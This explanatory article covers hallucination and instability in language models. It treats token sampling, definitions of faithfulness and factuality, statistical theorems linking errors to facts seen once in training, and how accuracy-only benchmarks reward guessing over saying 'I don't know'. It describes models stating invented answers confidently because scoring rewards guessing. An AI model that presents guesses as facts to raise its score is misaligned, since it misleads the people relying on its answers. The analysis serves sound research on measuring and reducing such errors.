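# Hallucination and instability in language models, and what they mean for trusting factual answers

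## What hallucination and instability mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and offer them as assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice. Two failures limit how far people can rely on the answers. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. *Instability* is a change in the substance of an answer when the meaning of the question has not changed. They often occur together, but either can occur alone, so asking the same question again, which is the easiest check for a user, catches only some false answers.

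### How a model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Training makes true continuations more probable, but no step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true.

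*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. In the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", the missing word has a probability of 0.6 of being "raise", 0.3 of being "cut" and 0.1 of being "hold". *Greedy* choice takes the most probable token, so the sentence always contains "raise". *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so four times in ten the sentence contains "cut" or "hold" instead, in equally good English.

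A setting called *temperature* (T) controls how often the draw picks something other than the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities above become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which drops the least probable tokens before the draw. With a cut-off of 0.8, it drops "hold" because "raise" and "cut" already add up to 0.9.

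The facts in an answer can come from the model's weights or from the prompt. *Parametric knowledge* is information stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that an outsider cannot even verify whether a model has a given fact, since it may be absent or stored but hard to draw out. The prompt is everything the software gives the model: the question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or search results that come with them.

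Reliance on stored facts matters most in *knowledge-intensive tasks*, which people could not reasonably do without looking things up. The phrase caught on around 2020, with Patrick Lewis and colleagues' paper on retrieval-augmented generation (finding relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question) and with KILT, a benchmark that tied such tasks to Wikipedia. The models of that time are long obsolete, but the definition still applies because it refers to what people can do. Examples include finding out whether a later court overruled a judgment, checking the maximum dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, and working out what an unfamiliar abbreviation means.

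### A wrong abbreviation and a wrong dose

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, apparently without web search. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude said it was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain uses the abbreviation, and "I don't know" would have been a good reply.

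ChatGPT's answer opened by noting that the letters can mean different things in different contexts. This caveat applies only to the abbreviation, so the invented expansion still looks reliable. Each of the three answers is a *factuality error*, a statement that contradicts facts about the world. Almost anyone who needs to ask this question will be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

Suppose a hospital discharge letter gives a patient's dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, as 5 mg twice a day. A doctor asks a model to summarize the letter, and the summary gives the dose as 10 mg twice a day. This is a *faithfulness error*, a statement that contradicts the text the model was given or isn't supported by it. The model didn't need parametric knowledge to get the dose right, because the dose was in the prompt. Doctors prescribe both doses, so the summary looks fine to anyone who doesn't check the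 letter. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) warns of this kind of harm from summaries of patient records and machine-translated instructions for medicines.

Errors of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. Reiter (2025) objects to yes-or-no labels for this reason in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*. If a summary of a consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the treatment may change, but the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. A simple hallucination rate counts the two errors equally.

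### Faithful to a source, true of the world

"Hallucination" was first a positive term. Ji and colleagues recount that in computer vision it meant adding plausible detail to an image, for instance to sharpen a blurred one. Researchers in machine translation then used it for a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original work in that field looked at small changes to an input sentence that made the translation lose its connection with the source. Research on language models thus first treated hallucination and instability as a single observation, and only later as separate subjects.

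The older of the two main classifications comes from work on summarisation. It separates *intrinsic* errors, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* errors, which nobody can verify from the source, whether or not they are true. Ji and colleagues give examples from news stories. If an article gives 2019 as the year American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article about COVID-19 vaccine trials does not mention China and the summary adds that China has already started trials, the error is extrinsic, though the addition may well be correct and even useful as background.

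In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues tested how often such additions are correct. They found intrinsic or extrinsic errors in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. These results are for the summarisers of 2020, so we can't infer much from them about how often current models err. They do show why researchers came to treat "unsupported" as a warning sign for "false". That inference should be weaker for a model with far more parametric knowledge, because its unsupported additions are more likely to be true.

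This scheme fits chatbots poorly, because many questions come with no source text to contradict. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed the newer split into factuality and faithfulness. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), their faithfulness category covers conflicts with the user's input, conflicts with the surrounding context and lapses in logic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that both schemes are still in use and partly overlap. Intrinsic errors are roughly faithfulness errors, while an extrinsic error may be a faithfulness error, a factuality error or both.

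Faithfulness and factuality can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. Similarly, suppose the discharge letter in the hospital case says 5 mg by mistake and the patient really takes 10 mg. A summary that gives 5 mg is then faithful but false, and one that gives 10 mg is true but unfaithful. So a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means very little until its makers state what they compared the answers with.

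Liu and colleagues want evaluators to make that comparison explicit. An evaluator would specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of it the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source to follow when two conflict). They would then break the output into claims and mark each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. The reference world is the letter for the discharge summary and the actual world for PGGB, where the view is empty.

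The definition is tidy, but it excludes some invented claims that nobody can check. One of their examples concerns Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The prompt includes a document explaining that Freedonia is fictional, but the model's answer gives it a capital and a population of two million. The capital counts as false, while the population counts as unknown and so would not be a hallucination by itself, although the older scheme would call it extrinsic. For somebody deciding whether to trust an answer, an invented figure that nobody can check is hardly better than a wrong one, which is a good reason to keep "unsupported" in the definition.

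Dividing an answer into claims at all is a harder problem. One response may contain several vague claims, a difficulty for which Kalai and colleagues cite Kees van Deemter's 2024 paper on the pitfalls of defining hallucination. For example, "The drug is widely used and generally well tolerated" could pass or fail depending on the judge. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing an abstract set of errors, which works for a theorem but is not an option for a person scoring real answers.

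### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing. *Confabulation* (2024) lists reasons some writers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. The term does not suggest that the software has senses or consciousness, is less likely to stigmatise people with mental illness, and does not imply malice. However, many authors use it as a synonym for hallucination. One definition collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) is a response that sounds plausible but is incorrect. Kim and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a confident error that persists under every rewording tried. This narrower sense is worth keeping because people can test for it.

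Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication." But the word suggests a deliberate act, an implication that advocates of "confabulation" wanted to avoid.

In 2024 some philosophers proposed a more radical term, "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the philosophical objection to "hallucination" as the view that the term wrongly implies misperception, when the model is indifferent to truth. The argument has some merit because the same token-by-token process produces both right and wrong answers, so a word that suggests a malfunction is misleading. But the argument applies better to a model trained only to predict text than to today's assistants, whose later training aims partly to reduce errors. The label "bullshit" also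 covers true answers, so it cannot serve as a name for the errors people want to count.

Researchers disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination, and this affects measurement more than which term they use. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest could count "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" as a hallucination if the year was wrong. In a small survey of 24 first authors from such papers, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. The definition includes the words "as if it were true" because a hedged error, unlike a confident one, gives the reader a reason to check.

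### Three sources of instability

Wording is the most familiar source of instability. A *perturbation* is a change to the input, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or a new layout, that should not alter the right answer. But changing the input tokens changes the probabilities of the output tokens, and sometimes this changes the facts in the answer. In an invented example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model asked for a company's "Q2 2024 profit" gives $3.7 billion. Asked how much profit the company reported "for the second quarter of 2024", it gives $4.1 billion. At most one figure is right, but a user who asks once sees a single precise number and no sign that rewording the question would change it.

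Conversation history can also change an answer, and it is easier to overlook. Assistants include earlier turns in the prompt, so the same question asked at the end of two different conversations gives the model two different inputs. Some of the resulting changes are appropriate, as when a user who has mentioned being pregnant gets a different answer about a drug. A change is instability when the earlier turns have no bearing on the question, such as a chat about holiday plans. Earlier mistakes are a particular hazard because, as Kim and colleagues describe, a model can "snowball" an error by elaborating on a flawed premise in a way that keeps the text coherent.

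Sampling can also change an answer when the input stays the same. With the interest-rate probabilities above, two runs of the same prompt would produce different verbs 54% of the time. Greedy choice removes this source of variation in principle, although tiny numerical differences between runs on shared hardware can still change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. Many reruns differ only in phrasing, which is not instability. When Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model's responses across test conditions, the text matched exactly 34% of the time, but the label (correct, uncertain, or one of two kinds of error) matched 85% of the time.

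### Stable and false, unstable and mostly right

Agreement between runs shows how concentrated a model's probabilities are, but not whether they are concentrated on the truth. If a model gives the same false answer in 95% of runs, two runs will agree on it about 90% of the time, and the user will be reassured. A model that gives the right answer in 80% of runs will give one right and one wrong answer in about a third of pairs, and the user may give up on a source that is usually correct.

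Both patterns appear in real data. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four models twice on each of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and "I don't know" replaced the answer if they were not. Their scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, and its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Most of those ten lost points were probably correct answers that the second run failed to match. The remaining 9% were wrong answers that passed the consistency check. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell only from about 30% to 20%, so roughly two-thirds of its errors were stable enough to pass the check.

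## Why training on text produces false statements

Companies train language models in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In *post-training*, developers turn this base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Some false answers come from false statements in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 *Nature* paper that the PGGB example comes from, proved that a base model would make factual errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof links producing true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

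### The "is it valid?" task

Suppose a finite set of plausible statements is made up of valid statements, V, and errors, E. For statements about one person's birthday, E contains the 364 wrong dates, and V contains the right date and "I don't know", which isn't false. Let p(x) be the probability of statement x in the training text, and p̂(x) the probability that the trained model produces it. The training text contains no errors, so p gives E a probability of zero. The model's error rate is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

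In the "is it valid?" task, a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A language model can do this without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Theorem 1 relates the mistakes of this rule to the falsehoods the model produces:

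error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If statements above the cut-off make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the training text, δ is 0.1.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and, leaving aside "I don't know" for now, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each probability is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

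The proof deals separately with statements above and below the cut-off. Above it, the rule is wrong only when it labels an error valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Let B be the set of statements below the cut-off. The rule's mistakes there are the valid statements it rejects. These contribute p(B)/2 to its error rate, because half the test comes from the training distribution. The model's probability for B is within δ of p(B). Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must fall on errors. Adding the parts above and below the cut-off gives the theorem.

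Theorem 2 extends the result to a model that answers questions. The only change to the formula is that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong.

### Why pretraining leaves a model calibrated

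A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. δ measures a weaker form of calibration, using a single threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. This loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to what people wrote.

Suppose again that the model gives T a probability of 70% and the training text gives it 60%. Multiply the model's probabilities in T by 1 + α, then rescale everything to add up to one. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes of a lecture by Kalai at MIT, work out the effect:

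new loss = old loss + log(1 + α p̂(T)) − p(T) log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), here 0.1, so a slightly negative α lowers the loss. Training that can make such a simple adjustment will keep making it until δ is close to zero.

Errors are unavoidable only when a model is calibrated and also can't tell true statements from false ones. Horokh and Rizzo check the theorem against three models that never make errors. The first reproduces the training distribution exactly. The second picks valid statements uniformly at random, so its δ is zero, and it classifies perfectly. The third always outputs "I don't know", and its δ is close to 1 if the training text usually gives answers.

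Some evidence suggests that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training, but less so afterward. But GPT-4 is long out of date, and as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration over the statements a model generates.

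### Facts that appear once

Theorem 3 applies this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of all other questions. Each training example pairs a question with its right answer or with "I don't know". One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model can learn an answer only by seeing it in training. The important quantity is therefore how often the model will face a question whose answer was missing from the training data.

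Alan Turing found a way to use a sample to estimate the chance that the next example will be about someone new. Suppose ten training examples mention Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. If we remove one example at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, because two of the ten examples are about people who appear only once. By the same reasoning, the next example has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This fraction is the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. The rate is 20% even though half of the four people appear only once, because we divide by the number of examples, not the number of people.

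The answers about unseen people had no influence on training. One can therefore imagine that chance picks them after training is over. Whatever probabilities the model has settled on, its classifier then does no better than a coin toss on those people. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 turns this 50% misclassification into an error rate equal to the whole unseen share, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

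error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and a δ of zero. The corrections are 2/364 = 0.0055 and (35 + 110.5)/10,000 = 0.0146, so the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. The paper's informal version, in which 20% of singletons means at least 20% of errors, leaves these corrections out. They matter for small samples. With a million examples the bound is only 7.7%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and gives no information.

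These errors can occur even when a model remembers the facts it has seen only once. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes a calibrated learning algorithm that remembers every answer it has seen. For people whose birthdays it never saw, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example above, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is nearly tight. All of its errors come from these guesses. It guesses because it matches how often people write down an answer, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

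Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and the theorem sets no minimum on errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Whether to trust an answer therefore depends on how often people have written the fact down, not on how hard the question sounds. A model is more likely to be wrong about a date of death that appears only in one local obituary than about the capital of Burkina Faso.

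*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, describes a test of DeepSeek-V3. In May 2025, the researchers asked the model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Repeating the question exposed the guessing in this case because the model didn't keep giving the same date.

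### Does the singleton rate predict errors in practice?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often each fact appears in the training data to test how this affects hallucination. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

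This is half of what the theorem would give for a perfectly calibrated model. The two results are compatible because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. We therefore can't calculate an error rate from the singleton rate alone. When Miao and Kearns tried to fit exact coefficients, the values changed a great deal with the type of model, its size and the data, so they claim only a qualitative relationship.

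They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, models from around 2019, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements. They also tested the role of calibration directly, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. This made the smaller T5 model overconfident about the repeated facts. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start reduced it, by 8–10%. So less calibration allows fewer errors, as the theorem shows, but making a model less calibrated doesn't reliably reduce them.

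These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weak evidence of how much it affects current assistants. To measure that, researchers would need to count how often each fact appears in a company's training data, which companies do not publish. It is also unclear how to count copies. If ten websites copy an obituary, its facts are no longer singletons (facts that appear only once), but developers remove duplicates before training, which may make them singletons again.

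The theory also makes simplifying assumptions that affect its numbers, including that there is one way to write each fact and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text answers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. For example, Einstein's birthday appears in many training examples but few people need to ask for it, while someone researching a great-grandmother is asking about the kind of person the data leave out. The theory also assumes that facts are independent of each other. Most are not, which should reduce errors, because a model can often use related facts to guess an answer, such as someone's native language from their name and place of birth. Birthdays are close to the worst case because other facts about a person do little to predict them.

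### Poor models and false text

Some errors come from how a model represents text rather than from missing facts. In the spring of 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The rule for counting letters is simple and the training data contain plenty of spelling, but the model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

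The theorem covers such cases too. If even the best classifier that a type of model can provide makes many mistakes, every model of that type will have a high error rate. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word by looking only at the previous two. If a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", it can use only "out of" in both cases, so it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A better model would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help with birthdays, because the information isn't there.

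False training text also causes errors, because a base model that imitates it will repeat popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues do not analyse this formally, since it is obvious that a model can learn a falsehood that appears many times in its training text, but their theorem shows that cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent errors. They list two further causes. Some questions require too much computation to answer, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message. Others are unlike the training text. For example, few documents include the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, so some models may get it wrong.

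### Invented references

References to books and articles don't fit the theory well. Authors publicize their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a personal website, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In May 2025, without searching the web, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 4 model each gave the wrong title and year for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and two of them also named the wrong university.

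Kalai and Vempala had already concluded in 2023 that there is "no inherent statistical necessity" for models to invent references. They suggested limited capacity as a cause, because a model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters must also store everything else. The *Nature* paper likewise attributes invented references to a poor representation, and adds that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable than the neural network.

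This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact. The theorem sets a minimum error rate, so extra errors can't contradict it, and "the model represents this badly" can explain any excess. Nobody has an independent measure of how well a model represents references, so the theory can't be used to predict which well-documented facts a model will get wrong. A low singleton rate therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect errors and doesn't guarantee accuracy.

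### Is hallucination inevitable?

The claim that hallucination is inevitable has two sources, which people often cite together although they prove different things. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a "ground truth function" that fixes the single correct output for every input. The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some family, in every state of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also has to differ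 from the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

Xu and colleagues' proof is sound, but they define "truth" in it as a function built from the models' outputs to contradict them. It doesn't follow that any model must be wrong about birthdays or drug doses. They also state that their central theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine. Most current assistants can search, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

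In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. For example, if a whole number is drawn at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on, the chance of drawing a number greater than 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. They prove that some learning algorithm, given enough correct training data, can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, whatever the truth is.

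Their algorithm, though, is a lookup table that memorises the training examples and returns an empty string for any other question. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. By their formula, questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet would require more than 10³⁰ examples. The result refutes the argument that logic alone makes hallucination a practical problem, but it gives no reason to expect that a real model's error rate will be small.

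"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is the other source of the idea that hallucination is inevitable, mostly because of its title. The paper contains an early form of the singleton theorem, without questions or "I don't know" answers. The result applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala warn in the introduction against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated.

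The 2025 version of the *Nature* paper counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a simple example. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, without ever hallucinating. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle bring hallucination "all the way down to zero".

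Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but once it answers any question outside its training data, their construction can make that answer wrong "in some formal world". This claim is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) states the remaining limit more precisely: a system can avoid all errors by abstaining, but in some formal domains it may then be able to guarantee correct answers to very few questions. The database example therefore shows that hallucination is not inevitable, but how much a model must leave unanswered is still an open question.

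### What abstention costs

The *Nature* paper reports results for two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, the same 4,326 short factual questions used in its consistency check. o4-mini declined to answer 2.6% of the questions, got 20.6% right and got 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. Its share of wrong answers was 56 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its share of right answers was less than five points lower. But it left most of the questions unanswered, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

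*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test with questions drawn from a database of linked facts, also found that models left many questions unanswered. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of them, GPT-5-mini 49.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%. The effect of abstention is clearer in two older, smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which both answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, and the whole difference comes from Llama declining about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%.

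A model can have a lower hallucination rate without being better at choosing which questions to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the rate. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as GPT-5-mini, it would have got about 8% of all questions right and 29% wrong. GPT-5-mini did clearly better, with 16% right and 21% wrong, so its refusals were probably not random, although the two models may also differ in factual knowledge.

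Letting a model reason for longer doesn't remove the cost when the fact is missing from its weights. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a limit for facts that are equally likely to have any of m answers:

hallucination rate ≥ answer rate − (I + log 2)/log m

Here I is the amount of information the trained model contains about the right answer. For a birthday it has no information about, I is zero and m is 365, so the subtracted term is about 0.12. A model that answers 90% of such questions will therefore give a wrong date for at least 78% of all such questions, however long it reasons. To do better, it has to look the date up or decline more often. Developers have had little reason to make models decline more often because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

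## How scoring rewards guessing, and how error rates are measured

Most benchmarks report *accuracy*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In a post on OpenAI's website in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, which it would give up by declining to answer. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines.

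### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). At a 30% chance of being right, answering with no penalty (L = 0) earns 0.3 points on average, so the model should guess. Answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 with L = 1 and 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 with L = 3, so in both cases the model should decline. The break-even chances for the three penalties are 0%, 50% and 75%.

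Plain accuracy sets L = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove this for every question marked right or wrong, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Instead of deducting marks for wrong answers, an examiner can create the same incentive as a penalty of L by giving a blank partial credit of L/(1 + L). For example, if a blank earns 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

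Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was right slightly more often than GPT-5-mini but wrong far more often. With L = 1, o4-mini scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini, which had declined 63.2% of the questions, now declined 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer, not from knowing less. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, which suggests that roughly 9% of the guesses it had withheld would have been right. At that rate, guessing is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.1.

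Few popular benchmarks penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, gives a broken fix the same score as an admission of uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

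Developers use such scores to choose training data, algorithms and which version of a model to release. Kalai and colleagues conclude that another specialised hallucination test would do little good while the main benchmarks reward guessing. The incentive exists, but their evidence doesn't show how strongly developers respond to it. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

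### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which are questions that include their own scoring rule. For example, the prompt might include the rule that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should decline to answer if it is less than 50% sure. Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, but a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in its prompt.

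They tested the idea on SimpleQA with their consistency check, which replaces an answer with "I don't know" if a second run disagrees. They ran the four models with and without the check, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with one stated. In each cell below, the first number is the score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
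|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule is unstated, the check lowers every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points but improves every model's score when errors are penalized. A developer who cares about accuracy would therefore leave it out. When the rule is stated, the check helps in every case.

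The check works differently in the second column of scores. At L = 0 the prompt tells the model never to decline, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points come from that choice, not from declining, which can never raise accuracy. The experiment shows that a developer who can tell the model which rule applies doesn't have to choose between a good accuracy score and fewer errors.

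The effect of stating the rule alone is better evidence for open rubrics. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right when the prompt didn't include the marking rule, and 46% with an instruction to guess. At L = 1, stating the penalty without any consistency check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models declined more questions each time the stated penalty rose.

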